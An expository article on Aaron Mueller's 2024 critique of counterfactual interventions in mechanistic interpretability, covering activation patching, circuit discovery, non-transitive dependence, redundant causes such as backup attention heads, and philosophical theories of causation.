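# Aaron Mueller's 2024 critique of counterfactual interventions in interpretability

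## Before July 2024: how interpretability came to rely on counterfactual tests

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, a paper by Aaron Mueller dated 5 July 2024, is about a standard way of finding causes inside neural networks, which is to change one part of a network and see whether the output changes. Mueller, then a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University and the Technion, wrote it alone for the Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. He claims that when several parts of a network would each be enough to produce an effect, changing them one at a time can miss them. He also claims that if a part C depends on B, and B depends on A, C does not necessarily depend on A.

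Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a network's outputs by examining its internal parts. Mueller had helped build several of the methods that the 2024 critique examines. Mueller was joint first author of *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), which looked for the neurons that help a language model match verbs to subjects. Mueller was also a corresponding author of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which mapped networks in terms of sparse autoencoder features. These features are directions in a network's activations, learned by a separate small network, that are active on few inputs and often have a readable meaning. Mueller's critique concludes that counterfactual tests are still the most practical option.

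### Why correlation was not enough

Here, a component is any part of a network that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron (a single number within a layer), an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or a sparse autoencoder feature. A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input.

When large pretrained language models arrived in the late 2010s, many researchers studied them with probes, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues raised this problem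 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), and added that it is hard to separate what the network has learned from what the probe has learned. Tests of behaviour alone show what a model gets right without linking it to anything inside the model.

Intervening on a component deals with both problems. If writing a different value into a neuron changes the network's answer, the answer depended on that neuron's value. The choice of new value matters, though, because it may also push the network into an abnormal state. A few studies tried interventions in 2017 and 2018, and Vig and colleagues later made the approach systematic by giving each neuron and attention head its own causal score.

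They also pointed out that experiments on networks don't have a problem that drug trials have. In a drug trial, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person on the other drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a network, a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model twice and change only one thing.

### Hume, Lewis and the idea of a cause

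The reasoning behind these tests is much older than the networks. In 1748 David Hume gave two definitions of a cause as if they were one. The first is about regularity, with things of one kind always coming before things of another kind. The second is about what would have happened otherwise: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) argued that the second definition is a different idea from the first, and built a theory on it.

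David Lewis defined causal dependence using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been the case had something else been the case. He judged them by comparing possible worlds. "If event C had not occurred, event E would not have occurred" is true, roughly, when a world lacking both C and E is more similar to the actual world than any world that lacks C but still has E. E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events actually happened, the first condition is automatically true, so only the second needs to be checked.

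Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. His reason was preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him; the second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. Only the first assassin is a cause of the death, but the death does not depend on her taking aim, because the second would have shot without her.

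Chains of dependence distinguish the two assassins. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight. Lewis's rules hold the past fixed when we imagine the bullet away, so the second assassin has still stood down and the victim lives. No such chain runs from the second assassin to the death. Lewis therefore defined an event as a cause if a chain of dependences leads from it to the effect. "Causation must always be transitive; causal dependence may not be," he wrote. A relation is transitive if, whenever C stands in it to B and B stands in it to A, C also stands in it to A. Mueller's paper and the 2026 survey date the step to chains to 1986, but the 1973 article already contains the definition and the preemption argument.

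Interpretability researchers mainly adopted Lewis's test of counterfactual dependence. On his account, a positive result is good evidence of a cause, but a negative result does not rule one out. He set aside cases in which two causes act side by side and have an equal claim to being the cause of the effect, saying in a footnote that he had no firm opinions about them.

### A network as a causal graph

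The theory is easy to apply to networks because a network's causal structure is already specified. In the current statement of the framework, by Mueller and colleagues, the computation that turns an input into an output is a complete causal graph. Its nodes are components, and an edge runs from an earlier component to a later one that it influences. That graph is far too large to read. They define the task of mechanistic interpretability as extracting a smaller graph that explains how the model performs a particular behaviour.

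Components in this picture are mediators, a term from the causal mediation analysis of Judea Pearl and others. Vig and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, so part of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin. Similarly, the part of an input's effect on the output that passes through a given neuron is that neuron's indirect effect.

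Lewis's 1973 theory dealt with particular events that either happen or do not. A network's activations and outputs are quantities, and researchers usually average over many inputs (Finlayson and colleagues sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures). Lewis's 2000 version of the theory fits this better because it counts anything that influences how or when an effect occurs as a cause.

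### Activation patching, step by step

The most common test is activation patching. In Mueller's example, a model has to continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the researcher compares the logits for "is" and "are".

1. Choose a second input that differs minimally from the first and reverses the right answer. Here it is "The managers".
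2. Run the model on "The managers" and store the activation of the component under study.
3. Run the model on "The manager" and record the target metric, the number whose change will count as the effect. Here it is the score of "are" minus the score of "is".
4. Run the model on "The manager" again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one. Later parts of the network then compute with the new value.
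5. Subtract the metric in step 3 from the metric in step 4.

The result is the indirect effect. If *y* is the target metric and *a* the component's activation, then

$$\mathrm{IE} = y\big(x_{\text{original}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - y\big(x_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. Marks and colleagues use this form; the 2026 survey subtracts in the other order, so its signs are reversed. With invented numbers: if "are" scores 3 points below "is" in the ordinary run and 1 point below it after the patch, the indirect effect is 2. Feeding in "The managers" outright might have put "are" 3 points ahead. That would be a total effect of 6, of which this component accounts for a third when patched alone.

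Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias, measured proportional change instead. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it had when the word was "man".

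Researchers can also choose a replacement value without using a paired sentence. A zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and a mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a sample of text. A patching ablation, as in the manager example, uses the component's value on another input. Mueller counts all three as counterfactual interventions because each gives the component a value it would not have taken on the original input. Some researchers reserve the word "counterfactual" for inputs that change the answer.

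Replacing a neuron's value with zero or with its average can mislead. Zero has no special meaning for most neurons, so a zero ablation can put the network in a state that no text would produce. Sparse autoencoder features are an exception, because most of them are zero most of the time. For averages, Mueller borrows an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the joint values of two neurons lie around a circle, so their average is the centre, a point they never occupy.

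Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend paired prompts. Pairs are also more precise. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation picks out components that carry the language. But a pair reveals only what differs between its two prompts. If Joe Biden replaces Angela Merkel in a prompt about which country someone leads, patching will miss any component that registers only "the answer is a country", however much the model relies on it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that varying the metric and method can change interpretability results.

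### From single tests to circuits

Each indirect effect measures the role of one component. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers combine many such results into a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the workflow that earlier studies had followed by hand. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decides how finely to divide the network, and then patches repeatedly, discarding the parts that don't matter. In one example, the prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, continues with a number above 17. The metric compares the probability of such numbers with the probability of 17 or less.

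Conmy and colleagues automated the last stage with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, and at each component it tries removing the incoming edges one by one, filling each gap with the activation from a corrupted input. It then measures how much further the output probabilities have moved from those of the intact model, using a standard measure of distance between distributions, the KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold τ, the edge goes for good:

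$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here *G* is the full model, *H* the circuit so far and *H*<sub>new</sub> the circuit without the edge. On the 1517 task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less dependable on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It did poorly there when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but when it used zeros instead, it recovered one of the circuits perfectly at any threshold.

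Testing every component separately takes more computation as the units get smaller and more numerous. Marks and colleagues found sparse feature circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small language model that still yields nearly 600,000 features, so they estimated indirect effects instead of measuring each one. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of the metric (how steeply it responds to a small change in the component) by the size of the intended change. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they mostly used a slower, more accurate variant. They kept features whose estimated effects exceeded one threshold and edges whose estimated effects exceeded another.

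They then checked the finished circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit takes its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

with *m* the metric, *C* the circuit, *M* the full model and ∅ the model with every component at its average. A score of 1 is ideal. For completeness, the question whether the circuit has left anything out, they applied the same formula to the components outside the circuit, where the ideal is 0.

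No principle determines the threshold. For a case study of verbs separated from their subjects by a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set it rather high, at 0.1, to keep the number of features that people had to label manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance. The experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still use ACDC and face the same tradeoff, because a higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. They use ACDC because, in models above 160 million parameters, a faster gradient-based method recovered only 2 to 15% of the original accuracy at matched circuit sizes, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99%.

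Mueller objects that a threshold turns a continuous range of effects back into a yes-or-no judgment, so a component with a small measured effect is left out of the causal explanation. The size of that effect depends on which other components are active. Researchers sometimes intervened on groups of components. Vig and colleagues found that intervening on ten attention heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144 in GPT-2 Small. But Finlayson and colleagues intervened on neurons one at a time and left sets of neurons to future work, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe intervening on one component at a time as typical when researchers are still searching for a circuit.

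The result also depends on where researchers measure the effect. The 2026 survey describes ACDC as first finding components that affect the output, then components that affect those components, and so on back through the network. The algorithm Conmy and colleagues published does work backwards in that order, but it scores every removal by the change in the final output. It can therefore exclude an early component that strongly influences a later one, if little of that influence reaches the final output.

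## July 2024: dependence does not always pass along a chain of components

An early component can change a later one, and the later one can change the output, while the early component makes no difference to the output. Mueller illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, published in Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001). A boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker. The hiker sees it and ducks, the boulder passes overhead, and he lives.

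He would not have ducked without the boulder, and once it was on its way, he would have died if he hadn't ducked. So his survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder. But his survival does not depend on the boulder, because he would also have lived if it had never moved.

### The boulder in numbers

Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and *y* be 1 if he lives. Two equations then reproduce the story:

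$$B = A, \qquad y = B - A + 1$$

| Situation | A | B | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boulder falls and the hiker ducks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The boulder falls, but we force B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The boulder does not fall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two paths lead from A to *y*. The direct path subtracts 1, because a falling boulder is dangerous. The path through B adds 1, because the boulder makes the hiker duck. Setting A to 0 removes both contributions, and *y* stays where it was. (The formula gives 2 for a hiker who ducks with no boulder coming, which never happens in the story.)

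The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose one neuron lowers a word's score directly but also activates a second neuron, which raises the score by the same amount. Activation patching would find the second neuron and miss the first.

On Lewis's definition, the boulder caused the hiker to survive, because a chain of dependences leads from one to the other. Hitchcock sides with common sense and denies this. He proposes examining one route at a time, by imagining the cause away while holding fixed whatever lies on the other routes. Without the boulder, the hiker lives whether or not he ducks, so neither route makes the boulder a cause of his survival. The method also counts the first assassin's shot as a cause without using Lewis's chains, because the victim would have lived if the first assassin had not shot and the second had still held his fire. Mueller leans towards the view that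 causation is transitive only under certain conditions. His argument about networks requires only the weaker claim that dependence is not always transitive, which Lewis also accepted.

### When dependence does pass along

For the conditions under which a chain holds, Mueller turns to the computer scientist Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*. Suppose that B depends on A and *y* depends on B. Then *y* depends on A if there are values that satisfy all of these:

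1. If A = *a*₁, then B = *b*₁.
2. If B = *b*₁, then *y* = *y*₁.
3. *y*₁ and *y*₂ are different.
4. If A = *a*₂, then B = *b*₂.
5. If A = *a*₂ and B = *b*₂, then *y* = *y*₂.

Here *a*₁, *b*₁ and *y*₁ describe what actually happened, and the others describe an alternative. In billiards, a player's shot moves one ball, which knocks another into a pocket. If the player does not shoot, the first ball stays still, so the second does too. That outcome differs from the actual one, so whether the second ball is pocketed depends on the shot. In the alternative to the boulder story, there is no boulder and the hiker does not duck, but the hiker still lives, so *y*₂ is the same as *y*₁ and condition 3 fails.

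Mueller calls these conditions necessary and sufficient. Halpern's title mentions only sufficient conditions, but the article proves both. The conditions are necessary because, if changing A changes *y*, they are met when *b*₂ is the value B takes after the change. So once the two links in the chain are given, the five conditions hold exactly when changing A changes *y*. They therefore come close to restating the question, and the obvious way to answer it is to change A and observe *y*.

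Mueller gives two reasons for expecting networks to fail these tests. One is that many neurons feed into B, so no value of A is likely to determine B's value by itself. This reason is weak because Halpern judges every condition in a single fixed context, which for a network means a single input. The input fixes the activation of every neuron that A does not influence, so each value of A gives B a definite value, however many other neurons feed into it. Conditions 1 and 4 are then easy to meet, and the only open question is whether *y* changes.

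His argument depends on his other reason, the number of parallel paths. If B sits in a layer of *n* neurons between A and *y*, there are *n* paths from A to *y*, and the number grows exponentially with the distance between the layers. With 1,000 neurons per layer, one layer in between gives 1,000 paths and two give a million. Effects along different paths can offset each other. In Halpern's example, hot weather warms the body, but the warming triggers cooling that returns the temperature to normal.

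But as Halpern points out, the effects along several paths from A to *y* may not cancel, and then *y* depends on A after all. Counting paths shows only that transitivity is not guaranteed. Mueller recommends assuming by default that dependence in networks is not transitive, but he did not measure how often that is true. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a network, so the more likely problem is that partial cancellation leaves an early component's effect below the researcher's threshold.

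### Causal bottlenecks

Halpern also gives two conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for dependence to pass along a chain. First, each value B can take must result from some value of A. Second, B must lie on every causal path from A to *y*. Mueller calls a component that meets the second condition a causal bottleneck. In one of Halpern's examples, a student's grade can affect which city she moves to only through the university that admits her, so the university is a bottleneck. The hiker's ducking is not a bottleneck, because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly.

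In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the obvious bottleneck is the residual vector. Each layer adds its results to this running total, which the next layer takes as input. Mueller and colleagues explain that replacing a layer's entire output with its output on another input makes the model's final output exactly what that other input would have produced. The replacement explains little because it amounts to changing the input. Even if we know that a layer contains some concept, we don't know how the layer encodes it or how the model uses it. Neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features are more likely to be interpretable, but Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among them.

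He also writes that a causal chain would be transitive if its middle link were the entire residual vector. That is too strong, because having every path run through the middle link is only half of what Halpern requires. The other half fails in a story Halpern takes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed man plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. How he presses the button depends on the bite, the explosion depends on his pressing it, and every path from the bite to the explosion runs through the button. Yet the bomb would have exploded without the bite, because the bite could change which hand he used but could not stop him from pressing the button.

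Like the dog, a neuron may alter one part of the residual vector while the output depends on another part. Changing the neuron would then leave the output the same, even though replacing the whole vector would change it. A bottleneck prevents cancellation by paths around it, but it does not guarantee that an earlier component affects the output. Mueller's practical advice has the same flaw because he allows researchers to assume dependence if the middle component is a bottleneck "and/or" can be determined by the earlier one, while the theorem requires both conditions.

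### A succession feature with no visible origin

Mueller returned to the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues to show what an output-based test can leave out. They had taken text that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and confidently, grouped it into clusters using information from inside the model, and automatically built circuits for thousands of these clusters. In cluster 382, the model continues numbered sequences. For example, after instructions labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", it follows the next "Step" with "4".

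The circuit for this cluster combined two mechanisms. Induction features detected a repeated pattern, such as a word that had appeared before with a 3, and copied the 3 forward. Succession features promoted the next item in a sequence. One succession feature, 14579 in the attention output of layer 3, had no incoming edges. The circuit contained features that detect particular numbers, but it did not show how the model built this succession feature from them.

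The way Marks and colleagues score edges helps explain the gap. To score an edge from one feature to a later one, they change the earlier feature, hold everything between the two at its ordinary value, and work out how much the resulting change in the later feature affects the final metric. They therefore keep an edge into feature 14579 only if enough of its influence reaches the predicted word.

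Mueller kept their method and changed the target metric. The original metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). His was the negative activation of the succession feature itself:

$$y = -f_{14579}$$

The minus sign makes a feature's effect positive when removing the feature lowers the succession feature's activation. In a made-up example, if removing a number detector lowers that activation from 5 to 4, *y* rises from −5 to −4, and the detector's effect is 1.

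The cluster has no paired prompts, so the intervention was to set each earlier feature *a* to zero. He estimated the effects from gradients, as Marks and colleagues had:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{original}}} \cdot \big(0 - a_{\text{original}}\big)$$

This is exact only if the slope of *y* is constant between the feature's ordinary value and zero. He therefore used their more accurate variant, which averages the slope over ten evenly spaced points between them. He kept features with an effect above 0.4 and edges with an effect above 0.04.

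The new circuit contained a chain of increasingly specific features. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers. They feed features in layer 1 that detect sequences of numbers in any order, and these feed features in layer 2 that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain goes from features for all commas, to features for commas inside lists of numbers, to features for both the commas and the items in such lists. Induction features then pass this information to the succession feature. Mueller concluded that the feature does handle succession, but mainly for numbers. Marks and colleagues had described the succession features in this layer as general, advancing both numbers and letters. Cluster 382 consists largely of numbered sequences, which may explain some of the difference.

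Mueller calls the result an anecdote. It concerns one feature in one very small model. He labelled the features by hand, from the text that activated them and the predictions that changed most when he removed them. Marks and colleagues warn that such labels can vary between people. He did not test the circuit on held-out text.

The thresholds also complicate the comparison. They are the same numbers that Marks and colleagues used for the original circuit, but 0.4 now refers to feature activation instead of log-probability. Some of the new features may have appeared because the threshold was easier to pass. The example does show that moving the target to an intermediate component can recover steps that the original circuit omitted. It doesn't demonstrate cancellation, because the early features may have had an effect on the output that was too small to pass the original threshold.

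Mueller and colleagues' general definition of an indirect effect allows for this, because the target metric can be any single number, including the value of an intermediate component or the total of several such values.

### How much of the graph to keep

Changing the target in this way for every component would soon give the graph too many parts for anyone to read, and finding them would take far more computation. Even the circuit for one succession feature included features that respond to numbers inside citations of the form "[@12]". Cluster 382 contains many such citations, so these features may reflect that collection of text more than how the model counts.

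Mueller chooses between such features by description length, which is how much text it takes to describe the procedure the model follows. A feature for lists of numbers shortens the description of a succession feature more than a feature for citations does, so it deserves priority. He gives no formula for this, and the choice remains a matter of judgment.

The right balance also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need to know only which components affect its output. Someone who wants to predict the model's behavior on new kinds of text also needs to know at least some local dependencies, which are effects of one component on a later one whether or not the final output changes. Two models could give the same answers on a test set but reach them differently, and the difference would show in their intermediate steps.

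Mueller recommends that researchers, by default, read an edge in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it joins. If A connects to B and B connects to the output, researchers cannot tell from the graph alone whether A affects the output. He makes an exception for circuits like those of Marks and colleagues, where every edge score measures influence on the output.

He also asks researchers to state exactly what their causal units are. This matters most in path patching, which intervenes on a whole path through the network at once and so treats it as a single unit. Researchers cannot infer from the path's effect on the output what would happen if its influence had to travel through a second path.

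Mueller recommends using more varied data, drawn from more than one domain and not built from a single sentence template, to keep local dependencies from dominating the graph. If citations were a small part of the data, a feature that matters only for citations would have a small average effect and would tend to fall below the threshold. A rare but important mechanism could disappear in the same way. He also recommends testing the finished explanation on held-out data that differs from the original data in controlled ways. For the succession feature, one test could use lists of letters or Roman numerals to check whether the chain of number detectors still accounts for its activity.

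## July 2024: redundant causes are missed when components are tested one at a time

A component can look unimportant because its influences on the output cancel out, as the boulder's do, or because another component would have produced the same effect without it. Mueller illustrates the second case with another of Ned Hall's stories, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. So the breakage does not depend on either throw alone, though the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown. Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone.

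If Suzy's rock gets there first, this is a case of preemption, like that of the two assassins. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock passes through the space where the bottle stood. But the bottle would still have broken if Suzy had not thrown. In both versions, someone who canceled only one throw at a time would find the bottle broken every time.

### Two inputs on a plateau

Mueller expects overdetermination in networks when a component's response levels off. To put numbers on this, let a component B receive two inputs, A₁ and A₂, each either 0 or 1:

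$$B = \sigma\big(10(A_1 + A_2) - 5\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and is nearly flat at both ends.

| A₁ | A₂ | Input to σ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0.9999997 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.0067 |

When both inputs are on, removing either one lowers B by about 0.007, but removing both lowers it by about 0.993. The two separate effects add up to little more than 1% of the joint effect. Switching on either input when both are off raises B by about 0.987. The simplest gradient estimate is even less accurate than a single removal. It puts the effect of removing one input at 0.000003, because B's slope is so shallow when both inputs are on.

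If B were the average of its inputs, removing either would halve it, and a researcher would easily find both. The problem comes from the plateau, which is sometimes created by the target metric. The same function σ converts the difference between two words' logits into a probability. If A₁ and A₂ each added 10 to a starting difference of −5, removing one would lower the difference from 15 to 5 but barely change the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

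The data can also make components look redundant. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a component that predicts country names. The two neurons might always be active together on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would activate one without the other.

### Backups in GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla

Researchers had already found preemption in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and named them Name Mover Heads. To check for duplicates, they removed all three at once by setting each head's output to its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The difference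 between the two names' logits fell by only 5%.

They then repeated their search on the damaged network and found other heads supplying the name. They called the eight most influential ones Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact network, four of these already behaved much like Name Mover Heads. The other four did not, and one of them seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer they measured two quantities:

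- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, while everything else stays the same.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer's output might also disrupt the layers after it. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some of the later MLP layers (the other main kind of layer in a transformer) normally lower the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

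That figure overstates preemption because only the increase in attention layer 20 works like a backup. The MLP layers subtract part of what earlier layers add, which is closer to the cancelling paths in the boulder story. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

This kind of subtraction also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The reversal is stronger when the earlier layer's contribution is stronger. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also weaken the correction, so the change in output understates the layer's contribution. The reversal was absent in GPT-2.

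Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so backups can evidently arise without it.

### What a single ablation finds

Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, simple ablations would find the original cause and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. If it compensates fully, as Billy's throw does, ablating the original cause changes nothing, and the test misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when a backup restores 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. In GPT-2 Small, however, removing the three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues had found those heads by changing only their direct paths to the output, so other heads could not compensate.

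It is also debatable whether a backup counts as a cause. Billy's throw did not break the bottle, and the backup heads do not normally supply the name in the intact network, so a list of what produced a particular output can leave them out. But someone who plans to edit the model needs to know about them, because they determine what happens after the edit.

Researchers can find a backup with a second ablation. Once they remove the main component, the backup starts to affect the output, and they can see which parts of the network have changed their behaviour. Overdetermination produces no such change in behaviour. In the logistic example, A₂ stays at 1 whether or not A₁ is on, and removing either one barely changes B, so researchers can't tell which component to remove first.

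### Testing sets and testing in both directions

The only way to guarantee finding every redundant cause is to test every combination of components, which is infeasible. A network with *n* components has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Even testing only pairs would require too many tests for the nearly 600,000 sparse autoencoder features of Pythia-70M, which form about 180 billion pairs.

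As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, like the one Vig and colleagues used to choose groups of attention heads. It builds a set one component at a time, always adding the one that most increases the set's joint effect. Wang and colleagues had used a greedy search to look for gaps in their own circuit. They removed the same set of components *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, and compared the average logit differences, *F*, that remained:

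$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, removing the right set of heads *K* will disable the circuit but not the model. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the two. The greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets showed that the circuit was incomplete, but they usually mixed several kinds of heads and were hard to interpret.

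Greedy search also needs some signal at its first step. In the logistic example, the drop of 0.007 might be enough. But with a third identical input, removing one of the three would lower B by only 0.0000003, which would give the search almost no signal.

Mueller's other proposal needs less computation because it still tests one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda had advised researchers with paired prompts to use both noising, which puts altered activations into a normal run, and denoising, which puts normal activations into an altered run. When either of two components would be enough to produce the behaviour, denoising finds both. Mueller extends this to data without pairs by ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. A component belongs in the causal graph if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour.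 In the logistic example, injection gives each input an effect of 0.987.

Injection shows that a component can produce a behaviour, not that it did so on the original input. In the preemption story, it would count Billy's throw as a cause as well as Suzy's. A large artificial activation might also trigger the behaviour through a component that the model never uses for it. Combining both tests should therefore find more real causes but also more false ones, and Mueller does not measure either effect. He suggests that researchers first build toy models with deliberate overdetermination and preemption. Because they would know every cause in advance, they could count how many a method misses. Such models would not show how common redundancy is in real networks.

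### Evidence and objections

Mueller writes in a section heading that redundant causes "are systematically missed", and he infers that ablation methods probably find far fewer causes than researchers expect. His evidence is that networks contain a lot of redundancy, since researchers can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. This shows that a smaller network can do the same job, but not that two components of the original were each sufficient for the same effect.

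Mueller is more cautious in his limitations section. He writes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one is discoverable. He cites Heimersheim and Nanda as having demonstrated that overdetermination is possible in language models, but the circuit they describe is hypothetical. In July 2024 there was good evidence of preemption, while overdetermination, which is harder to detect, was still a prediction. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against overdetermination, since the usual tests would tend to miss it.

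Mueller anticipates the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the results. He doesn't name any such phenomena. McGrath and colleagues offer some support for his reply, concluding that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If that holds generally, single ablations will most understate the importance of the components that researchers most want to find. The objection is still reasonable for someone who needs only a few components that influence a behaviour, not a full account of it.

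Another objection is that the bottle examples involve events that either happen or don't, whereas effects in networks are continuous. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but replies that a continuous effect can still be tiny, and researchers usually discard effects below a threshold. In the logistic example, any threshold above 0.007 would exclude both inputs, and a lower one might include many irrelevant components. His reply works for effects that level off, but the objection succeeds where contributions add up, as his section on limitations implies.

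### Other theories of causation

If counterfactual tests have these problems, another theory of causation might do better. Mueller considers four:

- Regularity theories develop Hume's first definition. Mueller rejects them because they amount to treating correlation as causation, which would bring in false causes.
- Inferential theories look for rules under which a cause is always followed by its effect. Recent versions deal explicitly with overdetermination and non-transitivity, but he thinks it would be hard to get evidence that distinguishes their causes from strong correlations.
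- Conserved-quantity theories, associated with the philosopher Wesley Salmon, say that a cause passes on something like energy. Some older kinds of network carry a state from one word to the next, which might play that role. Mueller does not identify an equivalent in transformers.
- Complexity theories count something as a cause if including it shortens the description of the effect. He objects that a variable can help describe an effect without producing it.

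Mueller also argues that many non-counterfactual theories of causation arose because counterfactuals are hard to observe in settings such as clinical trials, a problem that experiments on neural networks don't have. He concludes that counterfactual theories are probably still the most useful. This is an argument from convenience, and it doesn't show that removing one component at a time is the right counterfactual test.

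### A more refined counterfactual test

Mueller's comparison leaves out a counterfactual definition built for cases like these. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, by three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. There is a way of setting some other variables so that the effect depends on the cause. As long as the cause keeps its actual value, those settings must not prevent the effect, even if we return variables on the causal route to their actual values.
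3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary.

When both rocks hit at the same time, we can imagine that Billy did not throw. The breakage then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is his. The equivalent step in the logistic example is to switch A₂ off before testing A₁, which reveals the effect of 0.987.

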